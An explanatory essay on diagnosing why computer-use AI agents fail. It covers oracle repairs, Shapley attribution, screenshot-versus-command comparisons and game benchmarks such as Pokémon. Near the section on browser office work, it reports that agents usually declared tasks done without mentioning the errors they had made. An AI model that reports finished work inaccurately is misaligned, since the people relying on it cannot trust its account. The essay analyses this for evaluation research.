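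The 73% does not mean that poor visual perception causes 73% of agents' failures. Each question stands alone and involves no actions or long tasks, so an agent's memory or planning had little opportunity to fail. About 58% of the questions include images, and a test with fewer images would have produced fewer visual errors. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. If models in early 2026 had mostly stopped making arithmetic mistakes, this selection would have removed most arithmetic questions before anyone counted the errors.

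Claude Fable 5.2, a language model that was also one of the models under test, assigned the labels. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This suggests the categories are clear, but two models can agree and both be wrong. The researchers checked some labels by hand but did not have human annotators validate them.

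Another result from the same exam supports the visual explanation without depending on anyone's labels. Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set as passed only if the model got every variant right on all four tries. With less reasoning, the share of mathematical and algorithmic sets passed fell by 42.4 points, but the share of visual sets passed fell by only 3.1. If the visual failures had mainly been reasoning failures, reducing reasoning should have affected the visual sets more. Evaluators of agents could likewise vary the reasoning budget and check which kinds of mistake go away.

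The exam also shows why one question about a screenshot is not enough to rule out a perception problem. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Most screens would be easier for models than these questions, but an agent that read each screen with 98% accuracy would read 30 in a row correctly only about 55% of the time.

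### Labelling failed runs

Reading the record of a failed run is the cheapest method, because it needs no new experiment. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, used it on agents that work from screenshots. They had a language model sort failures into four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Share of OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished | 82.6% |
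| Visual state misunderstanding | It misreads what is on the screen | 73.1% |
| Hidden operation blindness | It can't find an operation that is inside a menu or needs a shortcut | 67.1% |
| Grounding error | It chooses the right target and misses it | 27.5% |

The agent, based on the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 mini, had a success rate of 18.3%. Nearly every failed run must therefore have received the label "cognitive failure", which makes the label almost useless for telling failures apart. A failed run received about three labels on average, and the labels don't show which fault came first or whether the agent would have succeeded without it. Choi and colleagues report no measure of agreement between labellers, human or otherwise, so it is unknown whether a second judge would have produced similar figures.

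"Hidden operation blindness" is a useful category, but it doesn't fit neatly into perception or planning. One task was to add a "dissolve" transition to the first slide of a presentation. The agent understood the task and clicked the Slide menu at the top, but the setting was behind an icon in the right sidebar. The agent failed because it didn't know the software, not because it misread anything or lost track of its goal.

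Changes in how often each label appears can be as hard to interpret as the labels themselves. When Choi and colleagues gave the agent full screenshots from similar past tasks, visual misunderstandings fell slightly, to 69.6% of tasks, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. They concluded that clutter in the extra screenshots made the agent's clicks less accurate. The agent may instead have chosen the right target more often, which would have given it more chances to make a grounding error, because the judge could apply that label only when the target was right. The researchers' final system, which showed the agent small cropped images, reduced all four kinds of failure. This favours their explanation, but the system also included a separate check for mistakes.

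Researchers can learn more than a log shows by examining the model's internal activity. Aghzal and colleagues, whose web agent tried to type into search boxes that didn't exist, trained a simple classifier on this activity. Before the model had written a word, the classifier could often predict whether the next action would name something that was not on the page. Given one invented action and one valid one, it rated the invented one as more likely to be invalid about 80% of the time.

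They then altered the network's activity in the direction that the classifier had found. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, the number of invented actions per thousand would fall from 326 to about 96. This is stronger evidence than a label, because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour. But much of the effect disappeared when the researchers slightly changed the format of the list of available actions, because the classifier had partly learned about the format as well as about inventing actions.

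The early warning does not prove that the fault lay in planning, because the model reads the list of actions before it writes anything, and a misreading would also leave traces at that stage. The better evidence is still that the invented controls consistently fitted the model's strategy, which random misreadings would be unlikely to do.

Aghzal and colleagues also scrambled the network's internal record of the action list on steps where the agent had chosen correctly. In about half of these steps, the agent had used the same control earlier and could still recover the right answer from its history, so its memory compensated for its damaged perception. An experiment that damaged or repaired only perception or only memory could easily underestimate how much both matter.

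### When two repairs are worth more together

Suppose an evaluator tests Agent E on 100 tasks, first unmodified, then with a perception oracle, then with a memory oracle, and finally with both.

| | Own memory | Oracle memory |
|---|---|---|
| Own perception | 20% | 30% |
| Oracle perception | 35% | 80% |

If the evaluator repairs perception first, the score rises by 15 points, from 20% to 35%. If the evaluator repairs memory first, repairing perception then raises the score by 50 points, from 30% to 80%. Both figures are correct measures of the effect of repairing perception. Similarly, repairing memory adds 10 points if done first and 45 if done second.

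This can happen when a task needs both perception and memory. An agent might have to read an invoice number on one screen and enter it in a form ten screens later. If it tends both to misread the number and to forget it, fixing only one of these problems will still tend to leave it without the right number. The perception and memory oracles add a total of 25 points when used separately and 60 when used together, so at least 35 of the 100 tasks must need both repairs, assuming that neither oracle ever makes a task harder. An evaluator who tested each oracle only on its own would conclude that neither perception nor memory was a serious problem.

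The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way to divide a joint gain. It averages what each repair adds over every possible order:

perception: (15 + 50) / 2 = 32.5 points

memory: (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5 points

The two averages add up to the full 60 points, and they don't depend on which repair the evaluator tried first. They are a reasonable summary if someone needs a single number for each component. But they don't predict the result of any repair. Repairing perception alone would add 15 points to Agent E's score, not 32.5. The averages also don't show that perception caused 32.5% of the failures, since many tasks failed for two reasons at once.

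The averages also do not show the interaction that produced them. Agent F has the same Shapley values as Agent E, but its two faults do not interact.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 20% | 20% |
| Oracle perception only | 35% | 52.5% |
| Oracle memory only | 30% | 47.5% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Shapley value of perception | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Shapley value of memory | 27.5 | 27.5 |

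A team that can make only one repair should fix Agent F's perception and expect a large improvement. For Agent E, it might do better to wait until it can make both repairs. Evaluators should therefore publish all four scores along with any averages.

Two components need only four scores, but each additional component doubles the number. Perception, memory, planning and control need 16 conditions and can be repaired in 24 different orders. Each condition also needs many tasks. If Agent E had attempted a different 100 tasks in each condition, the margin of error on the 15-point gain would be about 12 points either way. Using the same tasks in every condition usually reduces that margin, but an evaluator with a small benchmark could still mistake chance variation for an interaction.

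Sometimes the purpose of the test determines which skill to repair first. An evaluator who counts memory as a target skill should start with perception, because the agency deficit is the shortfall that remains after perception is repaired. If Agent E has no trouble with its controls, its interface handicap is then 15 points, and its poor memory lowers its score by another 45. The 35% it scores with perception repaired best describes its agency. On a test of planning alone, memory would also be an access skill, and the relevant score would be the 80% that Agent E reaches with both oracles.

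## What happens when agents do the same computer tasks by screenshot and by text or command?

Oracle experiments repair one part of an agent and leave the rest alone. Several teams have made a less targeted comparison, giving agents the same tasks through a screen and through text or commands and comparing the scores. If only the interface changed, the difference would show how many points agents lose because of it. In most of these comparisons something else changed too, which is largely why their results conflict about which interface is better.

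### 440 tasks, attempted twice

The most closely matched comparison is *GUI vs. CLI*, in which Zhou and colleagues compare graphical user interfaces (GUIs) with command-line interfaces (CLIs). They started with the desktop tasks that Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built for *OpenComputer* and kept the applications for which the open-source project CLI-Anything already supplied commands. After some pruning and additions, they had 440 tasks in 18 applications, from LibreOffice to Godot, a program for making video games.

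The original instructions explained how to do each task on the screen, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the result, such as an Audacity project with three new tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order. They removed tasks that made sense in only one interface. Both kinds of agent started from the same files, and the same program checked what they saved.

Each agent also had to use only its own interface. The screen agent received screenshots and could click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts, but it could not open a terminal, even by clicking. The command agent had to make every change with CLI-Anything's commands, and declare the task infeasible if none would do the job. It could use a shell to find those commands and inspect files, but not to edit anything. Otherwise, an agent that programs well could have written a script to edit the saved file directly,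 and the test would have partly measured coding. The rules were instructions in the prompt, so the comparison depends on the agents having obeyed them.

Three models did the tasks both ways. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% by screen and 24.3% by command. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 55.9% to 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 49.1% to 25.2%. The best command-line result, 48.2%, came from the newer GPT-5.5, which was tested only by command. Comparing the best agent on each interface therefore gives a gap of 11 points, smaller than the 24 to 35 points for the same model. Even the same-model comparisons involved different harnesses as well as different interfaces, because the command agents ran inside Codex and Claude Code, which are designed for programming.

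Other comparisons gave quite different results. In an earlier, smaller one by Wei and colleagues, agents did only slightly better with the screen. On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did far better with commands, while *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they did a little worse with text alone than with text and a screenshot. In *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), screen agents more than doubled their success on programming tasks when they could also use a shell and edit files directly.

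| Comparison | Tasks | With the screen | With text or commands | Same model on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 440 on desktops | 59.1% | 24.3% | Yes, GPT-5.4 |
| Wei and colleagues | 343 on desktops | 73.0% | 67.2% | Yes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Gu and colleagues | 45 on phones | 22.2–33.3% | 60.7–68.9% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 75 on phones | 32.0% (text and screenshot) | 26.7% (text only) | Yes, GPT-4o |
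| Aggarwal and Welleck | 300 in programming | 22.9% | 50.7% (screen still available) | Yes, Claude Sonnet 4 |

### Commands that did not exist

Missing commands account for much of the gap in *GUI vs. CLI*. The checking program tests separate conditions, or checkpoints, such as whether the saved Audacity project contains a track called Bass. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all the checkpoints and found that the original commands could reliably produce the required result for only 37.6% of them. For the rest, there was no suitable command, or the command worked only in narrow cases or changed something without saving it.

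In one task, the agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD design. The command-line tool tried to read the design as if it were in the tool's own format, and crashed. The agent found no other command that would work and declared the task infeasible. This was correct under the rules, but it counted as a failure.

GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% of tasks with commands that covered 37.6% of checkpoints, even though passing a task requires passing every checkpoint in it. The pass rate is probably higher because the coverage figure counts each checkpoint once, however many tasks use it, and counts a command that works only some of the time as a failure. The pass rate can exceed the coverage figure, which measures how complete the commands were.

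The researchers then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, with people approving each stage, until the commands could satisfy every checkpoint. With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, higher than the best screen agent's.

Zhou and colleagues call 69.3% a diagnostic upper bound because the repair used information from the checker. GPT-5.5 read the checking program's code to find out what was missing, then tested the new commands against the same checks. The agent still had to choose the right commands, but the set had been fitted to the tasks being scored. Someone writing commands for Audacity without knowing the tasks would leave gaps, and the screen agent received no comparable help. The figure therefore estimates how much of the shortfall came from incomplete commands, but it is a poor guide to how well a command agent would do on new tasks. It is also not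 a strict maximum, because a stronger model might do better with the same commands.

For GPT-5.5, then, incomplete commands cost about 21 points, which is an interface handicap on any test that isn't about working around bad tools. The results for particular kinds of task are less tidy:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.4, original commands | GPT-5.5, original commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
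|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game development | 84.2% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 8.2% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 5.1% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 0% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 88.2% | 0% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
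| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 24.3% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The repair nearly quadrupled GPT-5.5's score on notes and references, so missing commands were clearly the main obstacle there. They can't have been GPT-5.4's main obstacle on documents, because it passed 5.1% of those tasks while GPT-5.5 passed 64.1% with the same commands. GPT-5.4 evidently had usable commands and didn't manage to use them, although it could do half of the tasks by screenshot. After the repair, GPT-5.5 passed three fewer document tasks and two fewer spreadsheet tasks, which could easily be chance. Its web score didn't change, even though every checkpoint now had a working command.

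### What 160 failed runs suggest

The researchers also read 80 failed runs by GPT-5.5 using the original commands and 80 by GPT-5.4 using the screen, and gave each run one main cause. They attributed 93.8% of the command failures to commands that were missing, incomplete or didn't work as documented. Of the screen failures, they attributed 61.3% to getting the procedure wrong or leaving it unfinished, and 38.7% to not finding the right control.

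The experiments don't fully support either set of labels. GPT-5.5 failed 228 tasks with the original commands. If faulty commands caused 93.8% of those failures, repairing the commands should have turned about 214 of them into passes, but passes rose by only 93. Many tasks probably had a second problem behind the first, as Agent E's did, and a reader who stops at the first fault in a log would miss it.

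A second experiment tested the screen agent similarly, by adding written steps to the instructions for 176 tasks, including which menu to open, which dialog to confirm and when to save. This should have helped a lot if the agent had been failing because it didn't know the procedure. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task, though its average time fell from 397 seconds to 315. The steps saved it some searching, but its failures came mostly from something else, such as misreading the screen, missing a control or losing its place in a long sequence. The labels don't distinguish these causes, because none of them covers misreading the screen.

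Some of the remaining command failures raise doubts about the check. One task asked for a sphere in a FreeCAD document with the label "Planet". On the screen, FreeCAD automatically gives a new sphere the internal name "Sphere", and the user changes only the visible label. The command agent had to choose an internal name, which the instructions never mentioned, and chose "Planet". The checker, which was the same for both agents, looked for an object with the internal name "Sphere", didn't find one, and failed the sphere's type, size and label as well.

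Working through the screen can cause a similar problem. One task was to make a four-page diagram of a software system, with labelled boxes on every page. An agent using commands can add a labelled box in one operation. The screen agents had to place and label each box by hand, and they ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

### Letting the agent write its own scripts

Wei and colleagues tested agents on 343 tasks in 14 applications. Their command agent could use CLI-Anything's commands, and it could also write Bash and Python scripts and edit files with them, which Zhou and colleagues later prohibited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 67.2% of the tasks with commands and scripts and 73.0% using the screen. The gap was about 6 points, compared with 24 for the same model in *GUI vs. CLI*.

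Scripts probably explain much of the difference, since an agent that finds no command for relabelling an object can write a few lines of Python to do it. Wei and colleagues also changed the tasks, leaving out applications that didn't suit a terminal, which would have helped the command agent too. Luck may also have contributed, since the difference was only about 20 tasks out of 343.

After the agent stops, their harness tries to save the file in applications where saving matters. This would have hidden some of the unsaved work in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' experiment. Two teams could set the same task and disagree about whether an agent can finish it because only one team's harness saves the file.

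Scripts were much faster. Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task with commands and scripts, and 622 seconds with the screen.

### Choosing tasks that suit one side

Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether people need things from their phones that a touchscreen handles badly. They had a language model write 45 such tasks, which people then checked. The tasks include deleting every installer file in the Downloads folder, listing expenses above the owner's average, and finding out whether anyone sent a text during yesterday's meetings. The command agents, which saw only terminal text, passed between 60.7% and 68.9% of the tasks, while the screen agents passed between 22.2% and 33.3%.

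The expenses task shows why. If the phone keeps expenses in a database, an agent with commands can send a query along these lines:

```sql
SELECT name FROM expenses
WHERE amount > (SELECT AVG(amount) FROM expenses);
```

An agent with a touchscreen has to scroll through the whole list, remember every amount, calculate the average, and then go back to see which amounts exceed it. With the query, the agent doesn't have to scroll, but it also doesn't have to remember the amounts or do the arithmetic. On a test of memory, using the query would remove some of the need for the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

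The screen agents and command agents also had no models in common. The screen agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the command agents included Claude Opus 4.7. So it is too strong to describe the interface as "the only variable", as a caption in the paper does. These results don't show how Opus 4.7 would have done on the same 45 tasks with a screen.

The gap was much smaller on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks designed for screen agents. Opus 4.7 with commands passed 71.8% of the tasks, and the best screen agent that Gu and colleagues ran themselves passed 69.3%. They also tried to write a correct series of commands for every task, but failed for 13, which involve actions such as copying text from a photo of a receipt, drawing freehand or taking a picture. Without those 13 tasks, the scores are 80.9% and 71.6%, and the lead grows from 2.5 points to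 more than 9.

The choice of tasks can reverse the gap between interfaces as well as widen it. In *GUI vs. CLI*, GPT-5.4 scored 35 points higher by screen than by command. If the benchmark had contained only game development, CAD and visual design, it would have passed about 60% of the tasks by command and 53% by screen. Picking those three categories after seeing the scores would be cheating, but a team interested in design software could have picked them beforehand in good faith and concluded that commands are better.

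Benchmark designers may also misjudge what an interface can show. Gu and colleagues count "which apps have been granted location permission" among the facts that no app displays, but Android's settings include a list of these apps. The screen agents did badly in this category but passed some of its tasks.

### Buttons without names

Zhang and colleagues tested models on 75 everyday tasks in 25 phone apps, including Spotify, Reddit and Google Maps. The models received a text description of the screen, with or without a screenshot. The researchers' harness built the description from Android's accessibility service. GPT-4o completed 20 tasks with text alone and 24 with both, while o4-mini completed 22 and 25. Both models are now old. Each attempted each task once, so a difference of three or four tasks could be chance.

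In about a third of the tasks, the agent failed because the harness couldn't retrieve the app's interface properly, which left the agent with little or nothing to work with. This happened in 25 tasks for GPT-4o and 23 for o4-mini, both with and without a screenshot. The screenshot let the agent see the button it needed, but the agent could press only what was listed in the text. Several times, the agent worked out the right next step but had no way to take it.

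An agent that taps at coordinates could have pressed those buttons. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test one, because their harness didn't support working from screenshots alone. Their examiners also stopped most of the runs that looked hopeless after four or five steps, so it is unclear whether any of the agents would have found another way.

When the text did capture the interface, the screenshot sometimes added information that the text lacked. For example, an agent with only text couldn't find the button for ending a phone call, because the button is identified by a red icon, but it hung up without trouble when it had the screenshot.

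How much text an agent receives can depend on the version of the operating system. Zhang and colleagues first tried a newer version of Android, but the accessibility service couldn't read the details of most of the built-in apps, so they went back to Android 11. On the newer version, the same models would presumably have had lower text-only scores.

### Tools that do part of the work

Aggarwal and Welleck tested agents on programming tasks in VS Code, a code editor. In one condition, the agent worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In the other, it could also edit files directly and run shell commands, and it could request screenshots as needed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 22.9% in the first condition and 50.7% in the second.

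Part of this is a clear interface handicap. On HumanEval, a set of short functions to complete, agents that used only the screen scored 25%. Agents with the extra tools scored 100% and never used the screen. The agents knew how to write the functions, but they often couldn't get the code into the editor by clicking and typing, at least within the limit of 20 steps.

The tools made little difference on general tasks such as changing the editor's settings or finding slow code, where Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% without them and 38.3% with them. On the settings tasks, agents used only the screen even when they had a shell.

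On larger programming tasks, a shell not only replaces the keyboard but can also search a whole project at once, run the tests and return the errors as text. Aggarwal and Welleck also gave agents ready-made commands, such as one that shows a live preview of a web page. Agents could have done everything these commands did by clicking in the editor. When recreating a web page from a picture, agents scored 23.5% by screen, 48.1% with file editing and a shell, and 79.5% with the ready-made commands.

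That last jump is hard to classify. The agents may have had trouble operating the preview by mouse, which would be an interface handicap, or they may never have thought to open it. A smaller test points to the second explanation. On tasks such as renaming something throughout a project, Claude succeeded 25% of the time, but 75% when the instructions told it to use the editor's own renaming tool, with the same screen and mouse. So it could operate the tool but hadn't chosen to. In *GUI vs. CLI*, by contrast, written steps turned only one failure into a success. The difference suggests that agents know some programs much better than others.

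Tools can also compensate for poor command-line skills. Gu and colleagues ran some of their phone agents with a plain shell, and then with four extra commands for querying databases and for finding, reading and writing files. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, improved by 12 to 14 points, depending on the harness. No other model changed by more than 1.4 points.

One reason was punctuation. A shell treats quotation marks and certain other characters as instructions, so an agent that wants to save the note "Don't forget milk" must write the apostrophe in a special way, or the shell will treat it as the end of the text. GPT-5.3 Codex often made this mistake, which is comparable to clicking just beside a button, and the extra commands handled the punctuation automatically. They helped GPT-5.3 Codex and hardly affected the other models, as the interaction hypothesis predicts for a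 valid accommodation.

### How much of the gap is left?

Comparisons of screenshots with text go back to 2024, when OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that depend on pictures, tested agents with several forms of input. As Aggarwal and Welleck point out, the models that had trouble locating things on a screen then were mostly those not specially trained to use one, so the early results are now mainly of historical interest.

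Screen agents have improved greatly since then. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for the corrected version of OSWorld. In August 2026, the highest score for a model working from screenshots alone was 86.0%, by Claude Fable 5. The highest score overall was 90.2%, by a system that could also write code. High-scoring agents have almost stopped using accessibility trees. Among entries above 40%, only AutoGLM-OS, a small model, used one. It scored 47.3%, and a version from the following month scored 48.0% without the tree.

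Code still seems to help. Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that lets it run code. The harness may well have changed other things too, so the whole 9-point gain can't be attributed to code.

An agent can score high on whole tasks and still have trouble along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and used AI judges to decide whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version and 83.4% on the ordinary one. Mistaken clicks were still among the common problems.

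Longer tasks remain harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The agent benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit, but only 41.7% for tasks completed in full. Both Claude scores are from a version of the benchmark with altered tasks and grading.

For ordinary office work, the best models now do almost as well from screenshots as with code. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) compares the two on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The screenshot agents received no document text or accessibility tree. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, with partial credit. When the same models had code tools and no browser, the top scores were only two or three points higher. Both conditions used the same instructions,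 some of which named actions in the Office interface, such as Cut (Ctrl+X). This may have slightly lowered the code agents' scores.

The larger difference was in cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. An evaluator with a fixed budget per task could therefore still find a large gap between the two interfaces, because the browser agent would run out of money first.

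Almost none of the remaining errors came from the controls. Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each one's lost points. Five of the models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Two tasks that require following a drawn line accounted for most of the points the top models lost, and all of the points Opus 5.5 lost.

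The agents rarely reported these errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent ended by saying that the work was done and mentioned no limitation. An agent that reads a 3 as an 8 may check its work carefully, read the same 8 again and find nothing wrong, so the unreported errors don't by themselves show a failure to check, which would be an agency deficit.

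## What have games, especially Pokémon, shown about interface help?

Video games often require an agent to explore and to remember things for more than a few minutes, which short office tasks rarely do. When researchers first gave language models a screen and a controller, most of the models could hardly play, so the researchers built harnesses to help them, and some then measured how much each kind of help improved the scores. Many of those scores come from early 2025 models and are now out of date, but how they changed with help is still informative.

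### Six games with and without help

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six well-known games, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles together. One bad push in Sokoban can make a puzzle unsolvable. The benchmark's harness has a perception module and a memory module, which evaluators can switch on separately. In the four grid-based games, the perception module reads the game's own data and gives the model a text table with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module lists the model's recent moves and the resulting positions, and adds short lessons about what to avoid. OpenAI's o3 writes those lessons, whichever model is playing.

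Ten of the models played both from images alone and with the full harness. These are their average scores, on each game's own scale:

| Game | Random play | No harness | With harness | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush | 116.5 | 91.7 | 309.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Ace Attorney | 0 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 7 of 10 |
| Tetris | 10.2 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 7 of 10 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 6 of 10 |
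| 2048 | 100.4 | 96.3 | 114.1 | 6 of 10 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 987 | 1,408 | 1,697 | 6 of 10 |

Across 60 pairings of ten models with six games, the model outscored random play in 36 (60%) without the harness and in 52 (86.7%) with it. Outscoring random play is a low bar, since even a tiny margin counts. With the harness, Llama 4 Maverick beat random play in Tetris by 10.3 to 10.2, although it had scored 11.7 without any help.

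Super Mario Bros. was the only game without a statistically significant improvement. It is not played on a grid, so the perception module couldn't provide a table of exact positions. Instead, o3 described the image, so the help was limited by how well o3 could read it.

The researchers also tested the modules one at a time on Sokoban and 2048. Some of the results are easy to interpret and others are not:

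| Model and game | No help | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sokoban | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, Sokoban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini, 2048 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini had a clear interface handicap, since it could plan well enough to score four times as much once it knew where the boxes were. GPT-4o scored nothing even with perfect information, so it evidently couldn't solve the puzzles, though it may also have had trouble seeing the boxes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks like Agent E, whose two repairs helped more together than separately, but with only three runs per condition, the resemblance could be luck.

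In 2048, the memory module raised GPT-4o from far below random play to slightly above it. This is odd because the whole board is always visible and the best move depends only on the board, so a player doesn't need to remember anything. Perhaps GPT-4o kept choosing a move that shifted no tiles, and the list of recent moves made this obvious. Or perhaps o3's lessons taught it a better strategy, in which case the score partly reflects the ability of o3, a stronger model.

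### Games that are hard to put into words

*V-MAGE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on five games that, like Pong, require the player to judge speed and timing. A few coordinates can't describe everything in these games, as they can in Sokoban. The model normally receives the last three frames, and the game pauses until it responds. Five people new to the games played under the same conditions, including the pauses. GPT-5, the best model, averaged 43.4% of their scores, compared with 11% for random play.

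Zheng and colleagues also gave the models a text description of the game state on one simple level of Pong and one of Flappy Bird. Most models did significantly better, so poor vision had been lowering their scores, but most still scored well below the human players. Part of the remaining gap may come from the descriptions. The researchers picked these games because text can't capture them without losing important information, and a model given a description without the ball's speed, for instance, would have to guess.

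Larger models gained more from the text than small ones did. Hu and Frank found the reverse when they made questions less demanding. The result also fails the differential boost test if the small models have worse vision. But a model that can't work out where to move the paddle has little use for the ball's exact position. As with pupils who can't do the sums, a small gain may mean that a second problem is hiding the effect of poor vision.

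Models also differed in which visual skills they lacked. On levels that tested single skills, most did far better than random play at locating objects within a frame, but almost none did clearly better than random at following a moving object. An evaluator who only paused the game and asked where the ball was would not have detected this problem with following motion.

Some of the standard harness's help may have done harm. The harness shows the model its own earlier reasoning, and several models kept repeating that reasoning while the picture changed. In Flappy Bird, Qwen2.5-VL 72B changed its reasoning once every 19.3 responses on average, compared with once every 1.6 for GPT-4o. Models that changed their reasoning less often also tended to rank lower, although Zheng and colleagues compared only five. Models that repeat themselves may be relying too heavily on this memory aid, even though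 they appear not to see the new frame.

### Raw frames and a paused clock

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all help. Models received raw frames, a description of the controls and objectives, and a notepad, and had to play ten games in real time, including Doom II, Civilization and Pokémon Crystal. A person using the same interface completed the first levels of a few games, so the interface was at least usable. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the benchmark.

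To test whether slow thinking was holding models back, Zhang and colleagues made a Lite version of the benchmark that pauses the game while the model thinks. The best score rose from 0.48% to 1.6%, but this may only reflect the smaller number of games in the average. On the full benchmark, the two best models each reached just one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land. That progress averages to 0.48% over the full benchmark's ten games, and would average to 1.6% over the three games in the Lite test set.

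Even if the pause helped a little, scores this close to zero can't show how much time pressure hurt the models, because a model that can't find the door of the first room will fail even with time to think.

### Programs that play by themselves

Another way to avoid time pressure is to have the model write a program that plays the game on its own. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 browser games, including Snake and Tetris. Each program has perception code that extracts object positions from a frame, helper functions, and a strategy that uses both. The setup allowed a model's strategy to run with either the model's own perception code and helpers or correct versions of them. Each game's scores range from 0 for the worst result among the 13 models tested to 1 for the best, so they don't measure how well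 a model played in absolute terms.

| What the strategy runs on | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct perception and correct helpers | 0.255 | 0.600 |
| Correct perception, no helpers | 0.036 | 0.120 |
| The model's own perception and helpers | 0.013 | 0.052 |

Most of the score disappears by the middle row, where the program has lost its helper functions but still has perfect perception. This suggests a different explanation from that of Tong and colleagues, who take the fall from the top row to the bottom as evidence that perception errors ruin the strategy. They describe helpers like `get_nearest_obstacle()` and `is_jump_safe()`, and a program that can look up whether a jump is safe has much less strategy left to work out. The oracle therefore provided some of the reasoning as well as the perception.

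The bottom row doesn't measure the models' own visual perception, either. Tong and colleagues also had Qwen 3.6 Plus watch the game directly, ten times a second, without giving it correct perception. It scored 0.357, about seven times what its program scored using perception code Qwen had written. So Qwen perceived the game much better than its code did, and an evaluator who wants to measure Qwen's visual perception should use the 0.357 score.

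### What the Pokémon harnesses supplied

Pokémon became the best-known game for testing language models in 2025. In the main games, the player walks between towns and catches creatures to train for turn-based battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, and the story ends with a series of harder battles. Battles pause until the player chooses a move, so slow thinking does little harm. But a full game takes a person about 25 hours, with plenty of backtracking and many things to remember.

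Enthusiasts and developers streamed Claude, GPT and Gemini models playing these games, each in a different harness. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, list what the harnesses supplied in mid-2025:

| Harness | Added to the screenshot | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable squares, the team's condition | Pathfinder | Summaries and a knowledge base in files |
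| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, the team's condition, money, colours of the map squares | Buttons, a small map that the model built | Goal tracker and notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, which squares the player can cross | Pathfinding agent, code, tools that the model made | Notepad, map markers, a "mental map" |

The results are hard to compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in about 406 hours. "Actions" and "steps" had no shared definition. An action may be a single step or, with a pathfinder, a walk across a whole town. All three harnesses froze the game while the model thought, so hours of running time mostly reflect how quickly the model answered. GPT-5 and Claude also had different map data, and a claim that GPT-5 planned better would have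 to rule out that difference as the cause.

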